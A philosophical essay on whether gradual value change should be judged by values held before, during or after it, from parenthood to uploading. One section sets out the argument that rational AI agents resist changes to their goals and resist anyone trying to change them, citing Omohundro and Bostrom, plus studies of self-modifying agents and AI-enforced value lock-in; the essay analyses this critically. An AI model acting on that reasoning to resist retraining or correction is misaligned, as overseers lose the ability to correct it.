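# Whose values should judge a gradual transformation: those held before, during or after it

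## The question, the terms and a five-stage example

People's values change over a lifetime and those of societies change over generations, often in small steps. Someone who takes each step willingly can still end up caring about very different things from those she cared about at the start, which makes it hard to say whether the change as a whole was good. The outcome may be a loss by her original values but a clear gain by her final ones, and each step may have looked like an improvement when she took it. The question is whether to judge the change by the values people held before, during or after it.

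Philosophers have mostly approached this question through individual lives, and their standard example is becoming a parent. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. His earlier self did not want the preferences that his later self was pleased to have. To the question of whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit replies with more questions: who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf?

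Emigration raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, discusses both cases in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Someone considering emigration can therefore predict that she would come to judge the move by values she does not yet have.

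For humanity as a whole, the change could go much further. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) describes the hopes of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. These hopes range from longer healthy lives and better memory to uploading, which means reproducing the detailed computation of a particular brain in a computer so that the person's mind runs there. Suppose humanity made these changes gradually. People as they are now adopt treatments that slow ageing and sharpen memory. Their descendants add brain implants that link them to computers. Some generations later, most of a person's thinking takes place in the computers. Finally, people give up their bodies and live as uploads.

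Each generation might welcome the next change. But people alive today might see the uploads, who perhaps care nothing for physical closeness or raising children, as the end of nearly everything they love, and the uploads might pity people living today. Bostrom suspects that people cannot tell which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up until they know the options better, and he thinks careful, incremental exploration may be the only way to find out. But exploring the options may also change what people care about.

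### Stages and standpoints

A *stage* is one state in a chain of changes, with its own values. Stage 0 is the original. *Values* are the things someone cares about for their own sake. A *standpoint* is the set of values from which someone judges a change.

Someone who takes the *initial standpoint* judges the whole change by the values people had before it began, as the man did when he dreaded turning into his friends. Someone who takes the *final standpoint* judges it by the values people have once it is complete, as the contented father did. On the *stepwise standpoint*, people at each stage judge only the move to the next stage, and nobody compares the start with the finish.

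If a change has only two stages, the initial and stepwise standpoints give the same verdict, because the people at stage 0 judge the only move. With three or more stages, the verdicts can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an ordinary example of a longer chain, falling in love. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, nor does having coffee with them, or later having dinner. But decades later the same person looks back and finds that the relationship has reshaped her preferences and plans in ways she could not have imagined at the start.

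### Changed values and changed beliefs

People can change their minds because their beliefs change or because their values do. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, separates the two. An agent has credences, which are degrees of belief about how the world is, and utilities, which measure how much she values each possible outcome. To evaluate an action, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will occur if she takes that action, then adds up the results. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book manuscript that shares its title with Pettigrew's later post, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Someone might leave it at home because the forecast has improved, which is a change in belief, or because she no longer minds getting wet, which is a change in value.

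Some apparent changes of value are only changes in what satisfies a value that stays the same. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. Pettigrew prefers sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays. He should ask for chocolate, and there is no deep puzzle about which self should decide, because both want an enjoyable taste and differ only in which flavour provides it. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because he treats a change in what will please him as a betrayal of what he cares about.

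Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues against extending this treatment to every case. Applied to the new father, it would mean that he always valued happiness and merely found out that children supply it. If that were true in general, the question of whose values should judge would disappear, because there would be one fixed set of values and people at later stages would simply know more about how to satisfy it. Her example of a mere change of belief is a person who loves chocolates, thinks there are some in a yellow box, and loses interest in the box on learning that it is empty, while still loving chocolate. But she points out that a theorist can always explain the love of chocolate by a love of tasty food, and that by a love of pleasure, until the supposedly fixed value is so abstract that it can't be used to predict anything about what the person will do.

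Ammann instead proposes that a change of values is genuine if it could have gone another way. A child who finds all violence atrocious may grow into a pacifist, or may come to think that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. The child's early revulsion doesn't determine which, so either adult has acquired something new. This test is less precise than it sounds because it depends on which alternative paths count as relevant, and Ammann admits that she passes over much of that difficulty. It is still enough to show that the fixed-values reading can't be assumed without argument.

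Large transformations usually change beliefs and values together. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) revived interest in the subject, distinguishes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise from experiences that change her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite only teaches her something. Having a child can do both, and uploading presumably would too. An upload who has stopped caring about the body may have discovered that bodies matter less than people supposed, or may simply have lost the concern, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

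### Decisions that change the standard

Ullmann-Margalit's account of "big decisions" explains why expected utility theory gives so little help with such changes. She says the theory works for middle-sized decisions much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) illustrates her scheme with food shopping. Writing the weekly list is a middle-sized decision, because the shopper has stable preferences and some expectations about prices, and can weigh the options. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes from the shelf is a small decision, with nothing to weigh. Replacing the shopper's whole approach to food with that of a friend from another culture is a big decision, because the shopper would have to weigh the options using the preferences that the decision would change.

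An earlier version of the paper, Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting* (1984/85), gives four marks of a big decision:

- It transforms the person's beliefs and utilities at their core.
- It is irrevocable, or nearly so.
- The person knows both of these things when she decides.
- The option she rejects stays with her afterwards, as a yardstick for how her life has gone.

Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires by which a person assesses whether an action is rational their "rationality base". She imagines someone who gathers all the information he can, has consistent desires, and chooses the option that best satisfies them. Some time later he is a transformed person with a different rationality base, and nothing guarantees that his choice will turn out well when judged by the new one. He could not have allowed for this in advance because he could not know what the new base would be. She describes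 him as having to choose from within the prison of his present base.

The 2006 paper puts the point more sharply, saying that the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases" (quoted in Ben-Menahem 2020, *Changing one's mind*). Ullmann-Margalit goes further and concludes that people adopt their most basic standards without any appeal to reasons, since all reasons come from inside some framework. Ben-Menahem rejects this conclusion. She argues that a person's convictions are not a set of axioms from which everything else is derived, and that people revise their norms when these lead to results they find disagreeable, roughly as scientists revise theories. This is a fair correction, and it makes the break between old and new selves look less absolute. The difficulty remains, though, because finding a result disagreeable already takes some set of norms,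 as Ben-Menahem grants, and the people at different stages may disagree about which results are disagreeable.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, applies the point to radical enhancement, which he defines, following the philosopher Nicholas Agar, as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. People who enhance themselves will later assess the decision by standards that the enhancement altered, so someone who chose badly by her old values may be glad of the choice. Similarly, a government may adopt a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected in advance, and the citizens may later welcome those results because the policy changed how they judge. Blackford claims only that such approval is to be expected. Whether it counts in a policy's favour is a separate question.

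Blackford does not think the problem stops people from making decisions in ordinary life. People make transformative choices all the time, partly because their present values already include some openness to having different ones. A medical student expects her priorities to change and has watched other people become doctors. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so Blackford recommends moderate enhancements first, with "successive stocktakes" along the way. This is sensible advice about risk, but on his own account people will carry out each stocktake with standards that the previous step altered, which amounts to judging from the stepwise standpoint.

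Ullmann-Margalit also suggests breaking big decisions into smaller ones. A couple can live together before marrying, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent chair there. What she calls "drifting" can look the same from the outside. A couple who drift into marriage may take similar steps to a couple who try living together first, and end up in the same place. But drifters don't realize that anything large is at stake as they make each small decision, and they see where the series led only in retrospect. She cites a study of lawbreakers, many of whom had come to a life of crime without ever deciding on one.

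We can judge both the outcome of a gradual transformation and the way it came about. The outcome is the life people end up living. Judging how it came about includes asking whether they saw what was happening and whether they could have turned back. A person may approve of the outcome but not of how it came about, or the reverse. The three standpoints and the example that follows concern outcomes.

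### Five stages in numbers

Take a chain of five stages, numbered 0 to 4. The road from present-day humanity to uploading will do as an illustration, with the ageing treatments at stage 1, the implants at stage 2, thinking mostly by machine at stage 3 and uploads at stage 4. Let V(i,j) be the score that people at stage i, going by their own values, give to life at stage j. Write k = j − i for the number of steps between the two stages, so that k is positive when people look ahead and negative when they look back. The scores follow the rule

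V(i,j) = 7k − 2k²

The numbers are invented to show a structure, and nobody has measured anything like them. In the example, people at every stage know exactly what life is like at every other stage, so any disagreement between them is about values, not beliefs.

| Judged by people at | Life at stage 0 | Life at stage 1 | Life at stage 2 | Life at stage 3 | Life at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
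| Stage 0 | 0 | +5 | +6 | +3 | −4 |
| Stage 1 | −9 | 0 | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| Stage 2 | −22 | −9 | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Stage 3 | −39 | −22 | −9 | 0 | +5 |
| Stage 4 | −60 | −39 | −22 | −9 | 0 |

Each row contains the judgments of one group of people. They score their own life 0, so a positive score means "better than how we live now" and a negative score means "worse". The term 7k favours later stages, and the term −2k² penalises distance in either direction. One step ahead scores 7 − 2 = 5, and two steps ahead scores 14 − 8 = 6, the highest score anyone gives. After that the penalty grows faster than the gain, so three steps ahead scores 21 − 18 = 3 and four steps ahead scores 28 − 32 = −4. For earlier stages both terms are negative, so the scores drop quickly, to −9, −22, −39 and −60 for one to four steps back.

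The rows differ because values change along the chain. People at stage 0 like life at stage 2 best, but people who have reached stage 2 like life at stage 4 best. If values stayed as they were at stage 0, the five lives would be in the same order in every row as in the top row. People at stage 2 would then see the move to stage 3 as a loss and stay where they were.

Scores are safe to compare within a row but need more care between rows. Pettigrew likens utility to temperature, which can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the example does not guarantee that people at different stages use the same scale. The −60 in the bottom row therefore does not show that uploads dislike present-day life fifteen times as much as present-day people dislike uploading. Theories that give weight to the values of every stage, including Pettigrew's, need a way to compare scores between rows.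 The three standpoints need only the order of the scores within each row.

Every step in the chain looks good from the stepwise standpoint, because people at each stage from 0 to 3 score the next stage at +5. The chain ends badly from the initial standpoint, because people at stage 0 score life at stage 4 at −4 and would rather stay as they are. The change was well worth making from the final standpoint, because people at stage 4 score life at stage 0 at −60 and would not go back.

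## Why a rational agent protects its present goals

In the five-stage example, the chain continues past stage 2 only because people's values shift along the way. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a sufficiently rational agent would try to prevent such shifts and keep its current values, whatever they are. This behaviour is called *goal preservation*.

In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains his reasoning. If he took the pill, he would murder some people, and more people would die. He doesn't want that, so he refuses. He might be content with his new values after taking the pill, but he has to decide beforehand, when he doesn't hold them.

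The general argument has five steps:

1. An agent chooses between its options by asking how well each would serve the goals it has now.
2. Changing its goals is one of those options, so the agent judges that by its present goals too.
3. After a change, the agent would act on its new goals.
4. An agent with other goals will usually serve the present ones worse.
5. So the agent will usually refuse to change its goals, and will resist anyone who tries to change them.

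In the first two steps, the agent judges from the initial standpoint, because when it decides it doesn't yet have any other goals to judge by.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He considers machines that can rewrite their own code. A rewrite that made a machine faster would benefit it for its entire future, but one that subtly altered its goals would do damage for just as long. He therefore expects such machines to study themselves closely before they change anything, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions pursue the same ones. Otherwise an agent that loves books might, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, end up with the goal of burning them.

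Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, meaning the things an agent wants for their own sake. Any intelligent agent will change its subgoals as it learns. He thinks preserving final goals could matter even more to some agents than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care whether a particular copy keeps running, so long as something with the same goals does. People tend to put survival first, which he attributes to survival being one of our final goals.

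### What a change of goals costs

The word "usually" in step 4 needs some explanation, and a simple formula helps. A commenter under the online post *Values determined by “stopping” properties* proposes measuring how far apart two sets of goals are by what one loses when the other takes over. Let U and V be utility functions, and let E_V(U) be the expected amount of U when an agent that maximizes V is in charge. Then

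d(U,V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

This is the loss, by U's lights, when a V-maximizer replaces a U-maximizer.

Suppose a library trustee must choose whether to fill every wall with shelves, give up a few shelves for armchairs, or replace the books with a café. Under values U only the books matter, under V only the visitors' comfort, and under W only how much company visitors find there.

| Plan | Score under U | Score under V | Score under W |
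|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Armchairs | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Café | 0 | 7 | 10 |

A trustee with goal U picks the shelves, which score 10 under U. One with goal V picks the armchairs, which score 9 under U, so d(U,V) = 10 − 9 = 1. One with goal W opens the café, which scores 0 under U, so d(U,W) = 10 − 0 = 10. Neither difference could be negative, because the trustee with goal U chooses the plan that scores highest under U from the same list as the others. As long as everyone has the same options, information and skill, an agent never gains, judged by its present goals, from replacing them.

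The loss from changing goals may be very small, though. V gives no weight to books, yet a trustee who adopted it would score only one point lower on U. If someone offered her a new reading room worth three points on U in exchange for taking a pill that gave her goal V, she should accept. The people at stage 0 are in a similar position when they score life at stage 1 at +5. That score could be read as a gain of 7 from longer lives and sharper memories, minus 2 for living with values that are no longer quite theirs. They would prefer to have the treatments without the change in values.

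The commenter points out that d is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The library example shows both. Replacing a U-trustee with a V-trustee loses 1 point as scored by U, while the reverse loses 8 − 2 = 6 points as scored by V. Going from V to W also loses only 1 point as scored by V, but going straight from U to W loses 10 as scored by U. So an agent can get from its first goals to very different ones through changes that each look minor at the time. The same problem arises if Gandhi is offered a series of weaker pills.

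### When an agent should change its goals

The proof that d can't be negative assumed that an agent's options don't depend on its goals. Bostrom lists several cases where an agent might deliberately change its final goals, and in most of them that assumption fails.

One reason for a rational agent to change its goals is social signalling, since others who can see its goals may treat it differently. Potential partners might refuse a deal with an agent they can't trust to keep its side, so the agent could benefit from making it a final goal to keep its commitments and letting them verify this goal. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, describes an agent that adopts a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and makes this known as a deterrent.

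The same thing can happen in the library. Suppose a donor will double the budget, and with it every score in the table, but only if the trustee really cares about visitors' comfort. A V-trustee would then choose the armchairs and score 18 on U, while a U-trustee would get no donation and score 10. Now d(U,V) is −8, so someone who cares only about books should take the pill. She would do better still by pretending to care about comfort, since she could then spend the doubled budget on shelves and score 20. The exception therefore holds only if the donor can tell real goals from faked ones.

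An agent may also change its goals to please or frustrate others who want it to have certain goals. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases in which an agent might accept a change under pressure. A chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But it might accept the change if it would otherwise be destroyed, much as a defeated army may accept terms that preserve some of its aims rather than be wiped out. A system that had become very poor might take payment to promote a marketer's products.

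As a more technical exception, an agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

The last exception, which matters most for people and doesn't depend on how others react, is that an agent may have goals about its own goals. Someone might want, for its own sake, to become a person moved by compassion. Becoming more compassionate would serve that person's present goals, so a rational agent in that position would make the change. Omohundro's artificial example is a machine whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function is zero. The machine would do best to overwrite that function, though he regards such a design as an oddity that nobody is likely to want.

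### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals may still fail to. Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. Wanting them requires only that an agent understand how its code affects the world, while having them also requires skill at self-modification or enough caution not to modify itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent's future self and any successor it builds as versions of one problem, since both are parts of the world that the present agent has to shape in advance. If the successor is far more intelligent than its designer, the designer can't check it by predicting each decision, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. The designer has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

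In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in self-modifying AI and found that a theorem of logic was an obstacle. They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. Before building it, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Because the two share their axioms, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

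Löb's theorem (1955) limits how far an agent can prove its own reasoning reliable. It says that if a formal system strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer. For example, proving "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is free of contradiction, which Gödel had shown no consistent system of this kind can do. An agent that proved all its own reasoning reliable could therefore prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

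The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove. But that successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid this. In them, each agent in an endless chain can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also suggests the cruder remedy of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

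Later work has looked for kinds of reasoning that avoid Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that stay consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that estimates probabilities from the arguments it has seen, without needing proof. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it, though nobody yet has a clear picture of how such a reasoner would work.

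*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, who showed that under strong assumptions an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of those assumptions is, roughly, that the agent can rely on its future self to choose well. If the agent can be wrong about this by ε, self-modification can look better to it by up to ε. This possible advantage goes away only if ε shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. So even agents that all want to pass on the same goals have no general guarantee of doing so, and their values may drift by accident.

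### Experiments with AI agents

Few experiments have tested whether AI systems guard their goals, and the ones below test the argument only weakly. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, studied whether language models would keep their preferences if they examined them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and found that GPT-4, the more capable model, had less stable preferences. If models came to resemble rational agents as they improved, we would expect its preferences to be more stable. But two models can't establish a trend, and much stronger ones have since replaced both.

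Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, let agents edit their own values. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5, started with a short value statement and improved a program over 15 sessions. Four of the statements came from a psychological theory of human values, and each urged one of openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement or self-transcendence. One control group got no values, and another got irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each version on a programming contest problem ten times with the statement fixed and ten times with the agent free to revise it.

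When the agents could revise their values, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank to about a third. The average score under openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and under conservation it rose from 511,544 to 536,851. Most of the revised statements were several times as long as the originals and full of task-specific advice. The agents didn't guard the values they started with, but those values concerned how to work, such as whether to reuse a proven approach, while the task stayed the same. They were closer to subgoals, which Bostrom expects any agent to revise.

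### Parfit's Russian

People sometimes protect their goals deliberately. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who replaces him as a corrupted later self.

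The young man reasons as Gandhi does, and his plan is rational by his present values. He also sees himself much as Bostrom suggests seeing software agents, as surviving only if his goals do. Parfit's case adds the man's wife, who must decide whether to obey him or his older self. If her husband asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she may well feel that he can't release her from a promise she made to someone else.

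The later man also has a claim, because the land is his by then and he will have to live without it. If he is the same person as the young socialist, he seems as entitled to change his mind as anyone else. If he is a different person, it is hard to see what right the young man had to give away the older man's land. His change of heart may not be corruption, either. He may have seen other landowners give away their estates with bad results for the peasants, in which case the contract binds him to the younger man's mistake.

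The young man's reasoning would also work for someone with the opposite ideals. A conservative landowner who feared turning radical in old age could tie up his estate in the same way. In the five-stage example, people at stage 4 score life at stage 0 at −60, so they would have a strong reason to prevent any return to it. The argument for goal preservation predicts what an agent with given goals will do, but it gives no reason to think that a person's first goals deserve more protection than later ones.

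### People who don't know their own goals

Unlike Gandhi in the pill example, people rarely know what they want or exactly what a change will do to them. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Yudkowsky (2006) goes further in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Changing the value system of FAI* (friendly AI). He says that a fixed utility function is a false description of humans, who revise what they take to be their goals as they think new thoughts and learn new facts. He suggests a simplified model in which a partly opaque box holds a description of the agent's utility function, and the agent can investigate what the box contains.

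The argument for protecting present goals survives on this model. Reading more of what is in the box helps the agent serve the goals it already has, so it should welcome that and resist anyone who tries to rewrite the contents. But the distinction between reading and rewriting requires the contents to be settled already, and those of Ammann's child, who could have grown up to be either a pacifist or a believer in a strong state, seem not to have been. If people partly write their goals by thinking about them, they can't protect those goals from every change without also giving up much of their reflection. Someone who froze her values at twenty would also freeze her confusions, and a society that did so would risk value lock-in.

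Parenthood also tests the argument, because people choose it even when they foresee that it will change what they care about. Bostrom offers several explanations. They may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake, or they may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept the change of goals that comes with them. They may also have conflicting goals and want to alter some to reduce the conflict. Each explanation makes the choice rational by the goals the person had beforehand. But with so many explanations available, it is hard to think of a choice that wouldn't fit one, so the argument predicts much less about humans than about a machine with one clear goal.

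Some human values also give no reason to protect them, because they concern only the life of the person who has them. Another commenter under *Values determined by "stopping" properties* values nature, literature, sex, democracy and the human species, but wouldn't mind if descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, provided those descendants were happy and didn't suffer much. Measured by what this person wants for the world, d is small even for such a strange future, though it is large for anyone who wants literature to exist whether or not they are around to read it.

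## Whether humanity should guard its values against drift

The argument for goal preservation concerns one agent deciding whether to let its goals change. To apply it to humanity, we would have to treat the species as such an agent, able to protect its present values as Gandhi protects his by refusing the pill. But humanity faces no such choice. Its values have changed many times without anyone deciding that they should, and a change that nobody chose as a whole is usually called *value drift*.

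In an Effective Altruism Forum post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that nobody living ten thousand years ago decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that complex states would arise or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while strong competition or considerable random drift continues, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

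### How values change without a decision

Competition is one cause of value drift. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines uploaded minds that can copy themselves and hire specialized mental modules. An upload that hires one module for arithmetic, another for language and finally one to make its decisions may outcompete an upload that prefers to keep these abilities. The eventual result might be structures far more intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. This is a hard case for judging the transformation by the values held after it, because nobody would be left to approve or disapprove. In a second scenario the workers are still conscious, but they spend their lives on drab, repetitive tasks because love, games and music no longer help anyone to compete.

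A population's values can change even if every member keeps its own goals and passes them on intact to its copies. Suppose 99 of every 100 uploads want time for friendship and music, and the other one wants only to work and make copies. If the first group doubles every year and the second triples, the ratio of workers to the rest grows by half each year. After twelve years the workers are in the majority, and after twenty-five they outnumber the others by about 255 to 1. Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if the music-lovers never died out, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. He adds that greater fitness wouldn't make the workers more deserving, any more than killing every mammal would make a plague deserving.

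The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, that selection is too weak. *Our Big Oops*, published on Overcoming Bias, describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago, when war, famine and disease soon removed any whose customs served them badly. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and, he argues, into a single elite world culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, and the activists people most admire push for changes that have little to do with survival, so shared norms can drift far before anything corrects them. Low fertility is his most plausible example. He expects that small, insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, could dominate the world within a few centuries.

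Bostrom asks whether the future will contain what people now care about, while Hanson asks whether a culture will last. Hanson replies to those who don't care about lasting that a lineage must survive to achieve anything else. That is true, but a culture could also survive by giving up everything its founders cared about. His argument is therefore a reason to fear some kinds of drift, but it could equally be a reason to abandon present values that lower fertility.

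New technology can also change values, and Garfinkel thinks it has mattered more than drift. He roughly estimates that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. People's approval of hierarchy was to a significant degree a result of farming, not their reason for taking it up. A commenter objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, whose climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and last a long time, but he still expects technology to explain more over long enough periods.

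Future technology could let people shape values more directly. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, of their children and of their own later selves.

### The case for guarding

When people lose something they value, they usually still want it back. If a town loses its library, its readers will campaign for a new one. If the town stops caring about books, nobody will campaign, even if rebuilding the library would be cheap. A loss of values can therefore be permanent simply because nobody wants to reverse it. The uploads in the five-stage example might be able to return to bodies and still never do it.

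Unsteered change also seems unlikely to reach the best outcome by luck. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues in another of his 2025 essays that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at. Bostrom argues that the apparent success of evolution and history so far, without much steering, does not show that unsteered change will keep going well. Observers would see a long record of success behind them even if life had failed on 99.9% of the planets where it began, because only the successful planets have observers. He adds that even a reliable past trend need not continue. His two scenarios show how intelligence and complexity could keep growing while the things people value disappeared.

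MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists three claims behind this picture, all of which its author finds contentious. The claims are that society is now fairly plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that periods of plasticity tend to give way to rigidity. If all three are true, a generation that declines to shape those values leaves them to competition, accident or less scrupulous people. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill grants that failing to fix one's values might look reckless, since an open society could one day fall to fascists, but a fascist could use the same reasoning to protect his regime from liberal democracy.

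### The Roman who freezes his values

Suppose a Roman senator could fix his society's values for good. He approves of slavery, foresees that later generations may not, and wants to prevent that change, which he sees as corruption. He is reasoning as Gandhi does about the pill. Many respected people would have agreed with him about slavery. The Good Future Project's *How Future Generations Will Remember Us* (2022) mentions that Aristotle defended slavery as natural, and that slavery existed across the world from the beginning of farming until the nineteenth century.

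If the senator had succeeded in preserving his values, there would still be slaves. Few people today would thank him, but they have no obvious reason to trust their own values more than he trusted his. People in many past societies approved of things that their successors found appalling. We probably do too, so making our values permanent would make our mistakes permanent.

Someone who takes the initial standpoint can answer that we condemn the senator by values that later changes produced. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) quotes the Victorian historian W. H. Lecky, who counted England's campaign against slavery among the few "perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations. He was judging it by values that the campaign had helped to spread. The online essay *Value evolution* goes further, arguing that no observation could ever show that morals had improved. On this view, values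 only become more adaptive, and people take up moral advances when these suit those in power. If so, abolition gives us no reason to expect the next change to be an improvement.

But the senator's approval of slavery may have rested on beliefs he would have recognized as mistaken. The historian in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes an old justification, found in Roman law and later used in the Americas, that slaves were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. A senator who cared about justice and mercy would have had to think again if he learned that many slaves had never fought in any war. To that extent, abolition corrected mistaken beliefs, and freezing his approval would have damaged other values he held. He can't tell in advance which of his approvals depend on errors, so his own values give him a reason to leave them open to revision. This reason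 doesn't apply to a senator who knew all the facts and approved anyway.

The Roman example is also one-sided, because open values have led to things we deplore as well as things we admire. Slavery became common through the same sort of unplanned change that Garfinkel describes, and we would think hunter-gatherers wise if they had managed to make more equal customs permanent. According to 80,000 Hours, MacAskill thinks the best research shows that abolition was not inevitable. The example is therefore good evidence for keeping the ability to correct mistakes, but much weaker evidence that values left alone will get better.

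In practice the senator would have failed, because he would have died and his successors would have disagreed with him. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that advanced AI could remove such limits. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and store copies in several places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed it, which he compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. The rulers could also secure their power in stages. If they could hold it for ten years, they might use the time to secure twenty more, and then forty.

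Value lock-in need not involve a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, and if so, parents who designed their children to share their morals could end it, even if they meant well. MacAskill also adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold becomes much narrower and is very unlikely to widen again. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and values could keep changing within the narrower range.

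Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values, and that software can last for ever but tends to rot. He thinks MacAskill's scenario depends on a single AI rapidly taking over the world, which he considers unlikely. Checking an AI against a stored original partly answers his objection, because firms and nations have no exact record of their earlier selves. The check would help less in situations the original never had to consider.

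### The reversal test

A critic may suspect that people who want to guard present values are just attached to what they are used to. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity owes an explanation of why the present level is the best one. If she has none, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to see either raised or lowered.

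The test can also be applied to values, such as how much people care about strangers compared with their own families. Someone who wants to guard present values may think it would be bad if future people cared less about strangers, and also bad if they cared more about strangers and neglected their families. But nobody planned the history that produced the present balance, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were exactly right.

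The defender can explain the coincidence. We judge a level of intelligence by its effects on other things we care about, and those stay the same while we imagine the level going up or down. When we imagine our values changing, we can judge the change only by our present values. An agent's own values will therefore look best to it whatever they are, as in the library example. They aren't an arbitrary starting point for the agent, because without them it couldn't call any change good or bad.

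This explanation clears the defender of the charge of bias, at least for basic values. But the Roman senator could give the same explanation, so it doesn't show that the values are worth keeping. Many people also wish they cared more about strangers. By their own standards the present balance is wrong, so they do look biased if they resist every change to it. The test still works for customs and institutions that people value only for their effects, and these make up much of what anyone would want to preserve. Finally, the explanation assumes an agent whose values are at stake, and humanity may not be an agent.

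### A generation is not a person

Humanity has no single original set of values. The senator spoke of his society's approval of slavery, but he wanted to freeze the values of slaveholders. The enslaved were also part of that society, and presumably few of them would have voted to make slavery permanent.

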